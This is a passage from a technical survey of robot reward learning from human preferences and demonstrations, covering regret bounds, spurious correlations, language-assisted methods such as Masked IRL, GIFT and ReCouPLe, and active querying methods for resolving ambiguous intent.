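Zhu and colleagues show that, for any n above 1, there are problems in which the policy that maximises the learned reward loses at least 0.1 on average. For example, suppose a robot must choose among three paths, where A is worth 1 and B and C are worth 0. A person compares A with B 10,000 times but compares A with C only once, and she has a 27% chance of picking C in that single comparison. If she does, the best fit gives C the highest reward that the learner allows, so the robot takes C and loses 1. Its expected loss is therefore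 0.27. More comparisons of A and B would improve the average accuracy but leave this loss unchanged.

A guarantee needs an assumption about coverage, which means how well the data represent the behaviour that matters. Let ε be the average size of the learned reward's error on the training trajectories. Suppose that neither the best policy nor the robot's policy produces any trajectory more than K times as often as the data do. Then

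regret ≤ 2Kε

The regret is at most 2Kε because the learned reward undervalues the best policy by at most Kε and overvalues the robot's policy by at most Kε, and the robot chose the policy with the higher learned reward. With ε = 0.01 and K = 5, the regret is at most 0.1. But if the data contain 100 different trajectories equally often and the robot always repeats one of them, K is 100 and the limit is 2, which guarantees nothing if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) use a similar coverage argument in *Pointwise or Pairwise* to turn a bound on prediction error into a bound on regret.

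The condition on the robot's own policy is hard to check in advance, because optimisation tends to pick behaviour that the data cover poorly. A pessimistic learner avoids the problem. It gives each trajectory the lowest reward that is still plausible, then chooses the trajectory for which this value is highest. If the plausible range contains the truth, then

regret ≤ R(best) − L(best)

where R is the true reward and L is the pessimistic one. Only the uncertainty about the best trajectory matters now. In the example, a single comparison leaves a wide range of plausible values for C, so the robot takes A. Zhu and colleagues prove that a pessimistic learner's expected loss shrinks at the same rate as the error above, provided that the data satisfy their coverage assumption. If C had been the best path, though, the pessimistic robot would probably have missed it.

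Pessimism is harder to put into practice. Tien and colleagues trained a second network to recognise behaviour that differed from the training data, and penalised the robot for such behaviour. The policies got worse, apparently because the robot also exploited errors in the second network. The proof assumes a valid lower limit on the reward, but the penalty was only as reliable as the second network.

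### Which findings later work supports

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of failure with a correlation they created on purpose. A simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red in the picking and pulling tasks and always blue in the pushing and placing tasks. The researchers then swapped the colours. The table shows how often a standard reward, learned from images with the Bradley-Terry formula, scored the right trajectory higher.

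| Task | Training colours | Swapped colours | Swapped colours, trained on all four tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick | 83.3% | 16.7% | 53.3% |
| Pull | 100% | 5.3% | 58.7% |
| Push | 100% | 61.0% | 86.7% |
| Place | 98.0% | 46.0% | 83.3% |

A score far below 50% means that the learned reward favoured a colour. But the same perfect correlation did less damage in pushing than in pulling, and when the learner received the cubes' sizes and colours as numbers, its score for pushing fell only from 100% to 98.7%. Whether a spurious correlation misleads the learner therefore also depends on the task and the form of the input.

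Work on language models also suggests, with some qualifications, that a reward model's accuracy is an imperfect guide to policy performance. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive correlation between the two in synthetic experiments, and rewards with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test for reward models, strongly predicted how well the models chose the best of several finished answers. When developers used a reward model for further training, the results also depended on whether it came from the same model family as the policy. Errors in a reward can do less harm when it is used to choose among a few answers than when it is used for training, because choosing doesn't change the policy.

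The choice of test data may explain part of the gap. Razin and colleagues point out that training applies the reward to the current policy's outputs, which may differ a lot from those in a standard test. Accuracy on a suitably chosen test can be informative. For simulated manipulation tasks, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 between policy success and reward accuracy outside the training distribution, although they compared only a few training methods.

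Shang and colleagues show that some errors hardly matter. If a reward is wrong only about outputs that the initial policy almost never produces, training on it gives nearly the same policy as training on the true reward. Their proof covers a simplified model with a single input, and the conclusion holds only for a limited training time T. The outputs' initial probability must be at most

2ε / (Δ exp(10B²T))

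where ε is the acceptable difference between the two policies, Δ is the largest error in the reward and B is the largest size of an output's features. With B = 1, extending T from 1 to 2 makes the permitted probability about 22,000 times smaller. This suggests that a language model which starts out competent and trains briefly is in less danger than Tien and colleagues' robots, which trained for a million steps and apparently started without any skill.

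### Ranking the recordings that could settle the question

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, study a learner that can ask for comparisons of existing recordings but cannot make new recordings. They built six small grid tasks with spurious correlations. In three of them, the agent must reach a goal while carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the agent usually stops at the goal, still water predicts success, and a learner may infer that the person wants stillness. In the other three tasks, the goal has the same position or colour in 90% of the training episodes.

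The proposed remedy, IMPEC, keeps a range of plausible reward networks instead of a single one. It selects the recording whose rank varies most across these networks. If some networks reward still water and others reward reaching the goal, this could be a recording in which the agent stops away from the goal. The person then compares it with recordings she has already ranked until its place is clear. Placing a recording in a ranked list of 29 takes about five questions and yields 29 comparisons, because a recording that ranks above the tenth also ranks above everything below the tenth.

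With the same number of questions, IMPEC had a higher average return than ordinary comparison learning in all six tasks, though every method did poorly in the task of finding the right door. In a task with lava to avoid, the average return rose from 8.7 to 17.7, mostly because fewer runs learned the wrong goal. The evidence is fairly weak, because each average comes from five runs and the difference was clearly significant in only one task (p = 0.01). In a separate test with 25 runs, IMPEC failed twice and the ordinary method failed six times (p = 0.08).

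IMPEC can only use distinctions that exist in the recordings. At the table with the laptop at the edge, no recording separates the two distances, so no question about those recordings would help. Chen and colleagues also warn that the method may be sensitive to wrong answers, which is plausible because one mistake during the ranking can produce many false comparisons.

### More examples or more scenes

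If the laptop never moves, no number of comparisons at that table can show whether the person cares about the laptop or the edge. After the laptop is moved, someone with weights (1, 0) chooses the left route 65% of the time. If she compares the two routes 25 times, there is about a 94% chance that most of her answers will correctly favour the left one.

More data of the same kind can still help if some of the examples break the correlation. In one of their tasks, Chen and colleagues found that the ordinary method became as consistent as IMPEC after 1,500 comparisons, five times as many as IMPEC used. More data also helped in Tien and colleagues' simulated running task, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward scored a bad policy above the expert. With 52,326, it scored the expert clearly higher, and the trained policy was still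 poor only because the optimisation had failed.

The results with coloured cubes are less encouraging. When Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained a reward on picking and placing together, using numerical inputs, increasing the comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task raised accuracy on picking with swapped colours from 57.3% to 69.3%. Adding the person's reasons for her choices, a language-based method, helped more. In the image experiments, training on all four tasks improved the standard method's scores considerably (see the table above). But training on picking and pushing alone left the score for picking at 16.7%, although the larger cube was red in one task and blue in the other. The reward also received a description of the task, so the rule "red when picking, blue when pushing" still fitted the data perfectly. Showing the larger cube in both colours within each task would have ruled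 this out.

Another option is to collect comparisons of the trained robot's behaviour. In each round, Tien and colleagues took ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the original data, and updated both the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward's test accuracy was high, but the policy was still poor. They call the experiment preliminary, and it doesn't show why the new comparisons failed to correct the reward.

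Lee and colleagues give a theoretical reason to prefer more scenes. They study a learner that receives numerical ratings of several actions in each scene and fits the differences between them. It chooses from a finite list of candidate rewards, one of which has the right differences. Apart from a factor that doesn't depend on how the ratings are spread, their bound on the squared error is

7F² / N_scenes + (12σ² + 8F·R_max) / N_total

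N_scenes is the number of scenes and N_total the number of ratings. F is the largest value that a candidate can give, R_max is the largest possible rating, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The first term doesn't shrink when the person rates more actions in the same scenes. Take F and R_max to be 1 and σ² to be 0.25:

| Scenes | Ratings | Bound, without the common factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.711 |
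| 10 | 10,000 | 0.701 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.081 |

This is an upper bound, so the actual error may depend less on the number of scenes than the bound does. For a weighted sum of known features, the corresponding bound depends on the total number of ratings once there are enough scenes. Both bounds also assume that new scenes resemble the training scenes. If a robot trained on a thousand kitchens that all had the laptop at the table's edge, it would have enough scenes for the formula but would still not have learned what to do when someone moved the laptop.

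The choice of clips to compare also matters. In another test by Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, the better clips of a pushing task had a blue background and the worse ones a grey background. When the researchers swapped the backgrounds, the standard reward ranked the better clip higher only 23.3% of the time. If both clips in each pair had shared a background, any fixed bonus for blue would have cancelled out, so training would not have favoured one. However, comparisons between clips with the same background can't show whether the person cares about the background itself, which matters if the robot can change it.

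## Using language and pretrained models to infer the missing intent

If the laptop is at the left edge of the table in every demonstration, the robot can't tell whether the person is avoiding the laptop or that edge of the table. She can resolve this by saying "Stay away from the laptop." The robot still needs the demonstrations to learn how far away to stay and how long a detour is worth taking. Several recent methods combine language and demonstrations in this way, using language models (neural networks trained on large amounts of text) to interpret what the person says. Some also use the models to fill in things she didn't say, such as that laptops and phones are both electronics.

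### Marking the parts of the state that matter

Masked IRL, the method of Hwang and colleagues, learns from demonstrations that each come with an instruction. The language model GPT-4o reads the instruction and a description of the 19 numbers in the state, then returns a mask, which is a list with a 1 for each number that matters to the instruction and a 0 for the rest. For "stay away from the laptop", the 1s should mark the positions of the gripper and the laptop.

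The reward is a neural network that takes a state s and an instruction ℓ. Training minimises

J = L_IRL + λ L_mask

L_IRL is the maximum-entropy loss, which is low when the learned reward makes the demonstrations probable. The second term is the masking loss:

L_mask = E Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

Here mⱼ is the mask's entry for component j, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with a random number between 0 and 1 added to component j alone. The sums run over states and components, and E averages over the demonstrations. Components marked 1 add nothing to the loss. For each other component, the loss measures how much the reward changes when only that component changes, so training pushes the network to ignore that component.

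When the laptop was at the edge of the table, the demonstrations determined only w₁ + w₂, where w₁ is the weight on the distance x from the laptop and w₂ is the weight on the distance y from the edge. If the mask marks x as relevant and y as irrelevant, randomly changing y alters the reward by half of |w₂| on average, so the masking loss is lowest when w₂ is zero. The learner now returns the weights (1, 0) instead of (0.5, 0.5). In effect, the loss tests the reward on tables that no demonstration showed, where the edge has moved but the laptop hasn't.

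If GPT-4o had marked the edge instead, the learner would have returned (0, 1), and the demonstrations would have fitted just as well.

### Why the mask is a penalty and not a filter

A simpler way to use the mask is to set the numbers it marks as irrelevant to zero before the network receives them. Hwang and colleagues call this explicit masking. However, the robot can't recover from a wrong mask. If the person also wants the cup upright but the mask removes the cup's angle, no demonstration can teach the robot about the angle.

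With the masking loss, strong enough evidence from the demonstrations can outweigh the mask. Suppose the right weight on the angle is 1, and any other weight w worsens the fit to the demonstrations by 5(w − 1)². If λ is 1, the penalty lowers the weight only to 0.95. If λ is 10, the weight falls to 0.5, and with half as much evidence it would fall to zero. Hwang and colleagues set λ to 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot.

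They tested the method on the mug handover, with the 242 simulated preferences described earlier. They trained on 40 preferences, briefly adapted the network to 30 others, and scored it on new trajectories with new object layouts. The main baseline, LC-RL, gives the network the same instructions but has no masking loss. LC-RL needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations as Masked IRL to reach a similar win rate, and explicit masking needed up to 33% more. With perfect masks, both masking methods beat LC-RL. With GPT-4o's masks, explicit masking did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, while Masked IRL kept its advantage.

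In the real-robot experiment, two experts guided an arm through 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. On preferences it hadn't trained on, Masked IRL had 59.4% less regret than LC-RL when given perfect masks and 44.8% less when given GPT-4o's masks, so about three quarters of the benefit remained despite the language model's errors. The experiment measured regret over a fixed list of trajectories, so it may miss some flaws in the learned reward.

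The instructions in the simulation described the features that the person cared about, but real instructions leave things out. Someone who says "stay away from the laptop" probably also wants the coffee to stay in the mug, but a mask based on her words may mark the mug's angle as irrelevant. A person who forgets about the laptop while steering may also forget to mention it. The masking loss then pushes the laptop feature's weight towards zero, as if she didn't care about it.

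### Clarifying a vague instruction

People also say things like "stay away" without naming an object. To infer which object they mean, Masked IRL gives another language model, GPT-5, the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the demonstration's start and end points. If the shortest path passes over a laptop and the person steered around it, she probably meant the laptop. When several interpretations fit, the model returns all of them and the learner trains on each.

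Hwang and colleagues tested this on six simple preferences for being close to or far from the table, the laptop or the person. They removed either the object or the relation from each instruction, leaving phrases such as "Stay close" or "Table". The model's answers included the right reading 76.4% of the time. It returned 1.12 readings on average, so it rarely gave more than one.

| Instruction used for the mask | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
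| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vague | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.670 |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.783 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.882 |

Precision is the share of marked components that are relevant, recall is the share of relevant components that are marked, and F1 combines the two. Clarification made the masks more selective but caused them to omit a few relevant components. These omissions probably occur because a wrong guess about the object excludes the right one, whereas a vague instruction leads the model to mark nearly everything.

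On new preferences, Masked IRL with clarified instructions had a win rate 21.4% higher than LC-RL with vague ones. This figure is somewhat optimistic, because Masked IRL queried GPT-5 in five rounds and trained on the most accurate round. The prompt also listed the three possible objects and gave advice on measuring distance to each. In a cluttered kitchen, the model would have to choose among many more possible interpretations.

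The comparison helps only when the person takes a detour. If the laptop is on the far side of the table, the shortest path already avoids it. A person who wants to avoid the laptop will take that path, so the demonstration contains no clue about what "stay away" refers to.

### Carrying a goal over to new objects

A robot can learn from a mask that the laptop matters, but not that the person would feel the same about a phone. GIFT, a method by Amin and colleagues, addresses this limitation in three steps, each using GPT-4o.

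The model first receives pairs of movements from the same scene, one that the person preferred and one from a default planner. Each movement is a list of measurements over time, such as the distance between the mug and the laptop. The model proposes three possible motives in order of likelihood. The prompt requires it to name categories instead of objects, such as "avoid sharp objects near fruit" rather than "avoid scalpels near peaches". It then writes a question that groups the relevant objects, such as "is this a fruit?". In a new scene, the model matches each new object to a training object with the same role or labels it a distractor.

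The robot can then score a new trajectory ξ' with the reward it already has:

R̃(ξ') = R(f(ξ'))

Here f replaces each new object with its match and leaves the arm's positions unchanged. Once the model has matched modelling clay to a paintbrush, packing the clay receives the same reward as packing the paintbrush.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 objects, and no task used the same object in both training and testing.

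| Task | What the simulated person wanted |
| --- | --- |
| Place a mug | Keep liquids away from objects that water could damage |
| Sweep a spill | Move paper items away from the liquid |
| Pack a backpack | Pack art supplies or, in a variant, reading material |
| Fill a drawer | Store valuables or, in a variant, electronics |

One baseline matched objects by the similarity of their images, and another by the similarity of their written descriptions. A third used GPT-4o to match the objects without giving it the inferred intent. GIFT had the highest win rate in all four tasks, leading the next best method by about 7% in the first two and 20% in the last two.

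The similarity baselines tended to confuse a paintbrush with a toothbrush or a broomstick. They made many such errors even when the researchers chose the similarity threshold using the test answers. The baseline without an intent is more informative because it had the same general knowledge as GIFT but no information from the demonstrations. It often treated relevant objects as distractors, so GIFT's advantage can't come from the language model's knowledge alone.

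On a real arm, the researchers repeatedly offered each method four trajectories, each moving a different object. The project page of Amin and colleagues shows which object each method favoured:

| Intent | GIFT | Image similarity | Text similarity | GPT-4o without intent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pack art supplies | Modelling clay | Dish scrubber | Toothbrush | Salt shaker |
| Store valuables | iPhone | Paper ring | Digital clock | Hand sanitiser |

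When the intent changed from valuables to electronics, GIFT picked a headset and treated a bracelet as a distractor. Choosing among four objects is much easier than planning freely, but the test shows the intent affected the choice.

The evidence that GPT-4o inferred the right intents is weaker. Amin and colleagues found that its sentences scored higher on similarity to the true intent than a generic sentence such as "the human prefers to move objects". An intent that is slightly too broad or too narrow would probably also beat the generic sentence.

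### What the error bound guarantees

Swapping objects could distort the reward, so Amin and colleagues derive a limit on the distortion. Let K(s, s' | ω̂) be the similarity of two states under the inferred intent ω̂, on a scale from 0 to 1. They assume that the learned reward R differs by at most L(1 − K) between any two states, for some constant L. It follows that

|R(f(ξ')) − R(ξ')| ≤ L Σₜ (1 − K(f(s'ₜ), s'ₜ | ω̂))

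where the sum runs over the time steps of the trajectory.

This bound compares the learned reward after the swap with the one before it, and neither is the person's true reward. The second term is the value the old reward gives to clay directly, and GIFT exists because that value may be arbitrary. If the assumption held, the old reward would already value clay and paintbrushes almost equally, and the robot wouldn't need the swap.

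The similarities in the experiments are also either 0 or 1. Every object the model matches has a similarity of 1, so the bound on its error is zero even when the match is wrong. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption suits continuous similarities better and offer the bound mainly as intuition.

A useful guarantee would compare the robot's score with the person's true reward R*. The error at each step is at most

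|R(f(s')) − R*(f(s'))| + |R*(f(s')) − R*(s')|

The first part is the learned reward's error in a training situation, which researchers can measure in the usual way. The second is the difference in how much the person values the new object and the object it was matched to. This difference is small if the objects are similar under her true intent, but it may be large if they are similar only under an inferred intent that differs from hers.

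Suppose she wants art supplies packed, which are worth 1 each, and everything else is worth 0. She demonstrates with paintbrushes. Three inferred intents fit what she did:

| Inferred intent | Watercolours | Modelling clay | Calculator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pack painting supplies | Packs | Leaves out | Leaves out |
| Pack art supplies | Packs | Packs | Leaves out |
| Pack school supplies | Packs | Packs | Packs |

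With the last intent, the robot scores the calculator as a paintbrush, giving it a value of 1 instead of 0, but the bound allows no error.

An inferred intent that is too narrow is easy to correct, because a single demonstration with clay rules out "painting supplies". Nothing the person packs can rule out "school supplies", since every art supply in the example is also a school supply. The robot would have to see her leave a calculator behind, or consider how unlikely she would be to pick only art supplies if she were packing school supplies in general. If 10 of 40 school supplies are for art, three picked at random would all be for art only about 1% of the time. GIFT doesn't compute such probabilities. Amin and colleagues list the unpredictable breadth of the inferred intents as a limitation, and note that the method cannot abstain when it is unsure.

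### Adding a reason to each preference

People can also explain their choices. In the experiments with coloured cubes, a standard learned reward favoured red cubes because the larger cube was always red in some tasks. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues proposed ReCouPLe to prevent this. Each comparison comes with a short reason, such as "the cube is larger", and the learner has to use that reason to account for the choice.

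A neural network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers φ(τ), and a language model turns the task description and the reason into lists θ and ψ of the same length. The reward is φ(τ) · θ. The method splits φ(τ) into a part that points in the same direction as ψ and a remainder at right angles to it. The reward splits in the same way:

r(τ) = r_reason(τ) + r_rest(τ)

In training, ReCouPLe applies the Bradley-Terry formula to r_reason alone and adds a penalty of (r_rest(A) − r_rest(B))² for each pair. Another term prevents r_reason from making up the whole reward. Suppose trajectory A beats B by 0.8 on r_reason and by 0.6 on r_rest. A standard learner predicts an 80% probability that the person prefers A, and it can raise this number by increasing either difference. ReCouPLe uses only the 0.8, which gives 69%, and adds a penalty of 0.36 for the difference in r_rest. It can raise its predicted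 probability only by increasing the difference in r_reason.

The table compares two versions of the method with two baselines after the researchers swapped the colours. The strict version uses the penalty above, while the loose version only encourages the reason part to explain more than the rest.

| Test with swapped colours (accuracy, %) | No reasons | Reason as an extra score | Strict | Loose |
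| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picking, numerical inputs, two training tasks | 60.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 | 63.3 |
| Placing, numerical inputs, two training tasks | 82.0 | 80.0 | 94.0 | 80.7 |
| Picking, images, two training tasks | 16.7 | 29.0 | 70.7 | 43.3 |
| Picking, images, four training tasks | 53.3 | 80.7 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Pulling, numerical inputs, four training tasks | 90.7 | 91.3 | 86.0 | 86.7 |

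The method made large gains where the standard reward did badly, but did slightly worse than the baselines where the standard reward was already good. When the misleading feature was the background colour, the loose version raised accuracy on the pushing task from 36.7% to 79.3%. The learner also doesn't need a reason for every choice. The strict version still scored 78.3% on picking with numerical inputs when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons.

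In both methods, most of the benefit comes from penalising the features that the words don't mention. Without the penalty on the rest of the reward, the learner with reasons averaged 72.6% accuracy with two training tasks, down from 87.2% and close to the 71% achieved without reasons. LC-RL fell short of Masked IRL because a network that receives an instruction as one more input can still use the laptop, the table's edge or any other feature that fits the demonstrations.

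These experiments show that reasons help a learner to use variation across tasks, but not that a reason would help if the laptop stood at the edge of the table in every task. The network that reads the trajectories starts without any notion of size, so if red and large always went together, it could fit the reason "the cube is larger" by detecting red. In the experiments, the larger cube was red in some training tasks and blue in others while the reason stayed the same, and size is the simplest feature that fits that reason in all of them. The tests with coloured backgrounds also reversed the colours between tasks.

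The reasons were also artificial. With the cubes, every comparison had the same correct reason. In another set of tasks, the researchers picked a feature at random as the reason, favouring features that contributed more to the difference in true reward. Real people may give a reason that sounds good but had little to do with their choice.

### Letting people choose what to compare

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked real people for more detail than an overall preference. Suppose someone watches two videos of a robot serving toast. In one, the robot uses its fingers, which is unhygienic, and in the other it uses the spatula but drops the toast. If she is asked which is better overall, she has to weigh hygiene against success, and the learner sees only her final choice. In the freeform method, she names the aspects she cares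 about and picks the better video on each.

The reward model takes a video and the name of an aspect, and the researchers train it by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to each aspect separately. It builds on a network pretrained on images and text, which should help it treat "speed" and "fast" as the same thing. The researchers then train a policy to imitate all the recorded behaviour, good and bad, with each recording's scores written into its instruction. When they use the robot, they ask for high scores in the instruction.

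The method was compared with two others on four tasks with a real robot arm, with 20 attempts per task. The overall-preference learner was given about as many labels as the freeform one or, on the shorts task, more annotator time.

| Success rate, % (Torne and colleagues) | Set a table | Serve toast | Fold shorts | Cube into the named bowl | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate aspects | 94 | 70 | 55 | 81 | 75 |
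| One overall preference | 77 | 10 | 30 | 19 | 34 |
| Imitation of demonstrations and successful attempts | 65 | 30 | 25 | 29 | 37 |

The cube task favours the new method, because an overall preference can't record which bowl the person will want later. The new method keeps its advantage when the cube task is excluded, averaging 73% against 39% and 40%. Each label also took a little over half as long to collect, because one pair of videos yields several. But in a simulated task of rearranging objects, learning from preferences about separate aspects succeeded 84% of the time and learning from an overall preference 79%, a difference within the margin of error.

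Keeping the aspects separate let the researchers combine them in new ways. In one simulation, a robot could place a nut on a left or a right peg. The demonstrations included fast placements on the left but only slow ones on the right. When the researchers asked for speed and the right peg together, the robot finished in 253 time steps, compared with 392 for the learner with an overall preference. Otherwise, the test tasks differed from the training tasks only in where the objects started, so these results are weaker evidence about new situations than the results with swapped colours.

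Serving toast was the only real task in which people freely named the aspects. Across 295 comparisons, they used 41 different labels, which fall into six topics such as hygiene and speed. The researchers describe the aspects in the other three tasks as predefined. They also report that in the shorts task, people first judged whether the robot made each fold at all, and paid attention to wrinkles and alignment once it folded reliably. It isn't clear how freely people chose these criteria, but the change suggests a problem for Masked IRL, because a person who doesn't mention wrinkles may still care about them and have had bigger problems to point out.

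### What people typically want and what this person wants

A language model is trained on text about many people, but not about the one teaching the robot. In GIFT's drawer task, it treats a paper ring as worthless and an iPhone as valuable. This is right for most people but may be wrong for a parent whose child made the ring, and demonstrations with a diamond ring won't show that the parent values the paper one. A better language model would make fewer mistakes about what people usually mean, but it would have no more information about this parent.

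Han, Kim and Jo (2026), in *RobotValues*, measured how strong such defaults can be. They generated 8,707 household scenes in which a robot must choose between actions that serve different values. In one, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman sits crying, and the robot can either mop the floor or comfort her. Ten vision-language models, which take images as well as text, tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. When told to prioritise a value that conflicted with their defaults, the models chose a wrong action about 80% of the time on average.

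Han and colleagues attribute this partly to the models struggling to recognise which action serves the requested value, so the 80% doesn't only reflect models sticking to their defaults. The scenes had about seven possible actions on average, and a random choice among seven would be wrong 86% of the time if only one counted as right. Language models also generated the scenes and labelled the values, and the tested models saw no demonstrations. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that a model will drop its defaults when a user says she is different.

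The objection applies to the four methods to different degrees. Masked IRL uses the language model mainly to identify which parts of the state an instruction is about. Some of its simulated people wanted the mug close to the laptop, and the method could learn this because the direction of the preference came from their words and demonstrations. ReCouPLe uses the model only to interpret the reasons a person gives. In the freeform method, people's own comparisons determine what "careful" means. GIFT depends most on typical opinion, because the model both infers what the person wants and determines which new objects count. In its tests, the model did switch between art supplies and reading material according to the demonstrations, but both are ordinary categories, and none of the simulated people wanted something that a language model would be unlikely to predict.

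A wrong assumption does less harm if later evidence can overturn it. Suppose a language model gives the typical reading of a demonstration a 95% chance and the person's unusual one 5%. If each choice she makes is 2.7 times as probable under the unusual reading, that reading becomes the more likely one after three choices. If the model had given it a 0% chance, no number of choices would raise its probability. GIFT is close to this 0% case because it settles on one set of matches and has no step for revising them. *QuickLAP* (2025) is closer to the case where evidence can change the result. A language model marks which features a spoken correction concerns, and the robot combines this with the person's physical correction to update the probabilities of different reward weights.

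Another approach starts with a reward based on prior knowledge and learns a correction to it from comparisons. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) tested this with a starting reward that was the exact opposite of the true one. The starting reward dominated for the first 30,000 training steps, but within 50,000 steps the sum of the starting reward and the correction agreed with nearly all of the true preferences. In related tests with camera images, the learner had a budget of 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons, whereas a person teaching a robot at home might give ten.

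More evidence also doesn't help if it fits both readings equally well. At the table where the laptop never moves, the language model's 95% wouldn't change. The robot could find out more by asking, as in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), where a language model interviews the user and writes down her preferences as rules.

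## Asking people about what their teaching left out

A robot can ask the person about the parts of the goal that her teaching left unclear. It has to choose its questions carefully, because she will answer only a few and it would learn nothing from many of the questions it could ask. In active preference learning, the standard approach, the robot keeps a probability distribution over the reward weights, shows the person two trajectories, updates the distribution when she picks one, and then chooses the next pair.

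### Choosing the most useful comparison

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, choose the pair with the highest expected information gain, which is the pair whose answer should reduce the robot's uncertainty most:

gain = H(w) − E[H(w | answer)]

Here w is the list of reward weights and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. E averages over the answers the robot expects. The same quantity can also be written as

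gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

In this version, H(answer) is how unsure the robot is about what the person will pick. H(answer | w) is how unsure a person with weights w would be, and E averages this over the weights she might have. A good question is therefore one the person finds easy but whose answer the robot can't predict.

Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that she cares about the laptop and that she doesn't. It could ask three questions:

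| Paths to compare | Picks A if she cares | Picks A if she doesn't | Gain in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two nearly identical paths | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| B spills the coffee | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| A avoids the laptop, B is much shorter | 95% | 5% | 0.71 |

Palan and colleagues' DemPref used an older rule called volume removal, which picks the question whose answer should rule out the most weights. This rule rates the first and last rows equally because the robot predicts that both answers are equally likely in each. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing two identical trajectories is an optimal question under volume removal. The rule works in practice only because the search for a question usually finds some other pair. It can still produce questions such as whether the arm should move at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. In their experiments, the robot learned faster with information gain,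 and people found the questions it produced easier.

Choosing questions by information gain also seems to work better than asking at random. In a user study in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), a robot that had used information gain was 1.95 times as likely to get the better rating as one that had asked random questions, though the difference was only borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05). But *Improving through Interaction* (2026) points out that late in learning the robot still chooses trajectories for what it can learn from them, not for their quality, so people may think it has stopped improving.

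A more serious problem is that information gain depends on what the robot already believes. If a distracted person's demonstrations have made the robot 99% sure that she doesn't care about the laptop, the gain from the question in the last row falls from 0.71 bits to 0.04, so the robot will probably ask about something else.

### Finding the neglected features

*Robots That Know What to Ask*, by Merker and colleagues, proposes Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), a method that uses the demonstrations to find neglected features. When a person pays attention to her distance from the laptop, that distance should vary less across demonstrations than when she doesn't.

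Some features normally vary more than others, so the researchers simulate demonstrators for every possible combination of attended features. They repeatedly draw ten demonstrations from each demonstrator and record how much each feature varies. This gives two reference distributions per feature, one for demonstrators who attend to it and one for those who don't. The robot then finds the set of neglected features that best explains the variation in the real demonstrations.

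For example, suppose the variance of the distance to the laptop averages 0.01 when people attend to it and 0.05 when they don't. If both reference distributions have the chi-squared shape that Merker and colleagues use, a variance of 0.02 across ten demonstrations is about equally likely whether or not the person was attending. A variance of 0.03 is 35 times as likely if they weren't attending as if they were.

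A feature the demonstrator doesn't care about will also vary a lot, so the robot has to ask. A language model first removes features that a typical person would consider unimportant, so that the robot doesn't ask about every apple and fork on the table. The robot then names the feature it is unsure about, using a template such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it.

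The learner assumes that in the original demonstrations the demonstrator paid little attention to the laptop and close attention to everything else, and that in the new ones the reverse was true. The new demonstrations therefore mostly determine the laptop's weight, and the original ones determine the other weights.

In simulation, a robot arm received ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then up to five new demonstrations. When the demonstrator had neglected one feature, ASQ recovered the reward better than requests about random features did, regardless of which feature it was. ASQ also did better when two features were neglected, though by an amount that varied with the pair. With four irrelevant objects added, ASQ matched or beat the random requests in every case.

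### When the scene kept a feature constant

Low variation in a feature doesn't always mean that the demonstrator taught it carefully. Suppose a vase stands so far beyond the end of the table that all the arm's possible paths are about equally far from it. If the reference variances are again 0.01 and 0.05 and the observed variance is 0.001, the observation is almost 1,000 times as likely if the demonstrator was watching the vase as if she wasn't. The robot infers that she taught this feature well and never asks about it. But the demonstrations contain almost no information about the vase, because its contribution to the reward is nearly the same for every path.

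Merker and colleagues mention features that stay constant as one cause of underspecification, but their test would miss it. Their simulations don't reveal this because every gap in them came from making the demonstrator ignore a feature. Simulating the reference demonstrators in the scene where the person taught might fix this. For a constant feature, both references would then have near-zero variance, and the test would favour neither explanation.

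The table with the laptop at its left edge causes a related problem. If the person carefully avoids the laptop, her distances from the laptop and from the edge vary equally little, so the robot treats both features as well taught, even though her demonstrations determine only the sum of their weights. ASQ assumes that features vary independently, which Merker and colleagues acknowledge is often false.

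Comparisons at that table can't separate the two weights either. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lets the robot change the scene as well as the trajectories. It samples several plausible sets of weights, plans the best trajectory for each, and picks the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain. It repeats this in different simulated scenes, for example with objects in other places, and keeps the scene that gives the most informative pair.

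With the laptop moved as in the earlier example, a person who cares only about the laptop picks the left route 65% of the time, and one who cares only about the edge picks it 35% of the time. The information gain is less than 0.1 bits, up from zero. The outer search looks for scenes in which the two rewards disagree more strongly, since these would give a larger gain.

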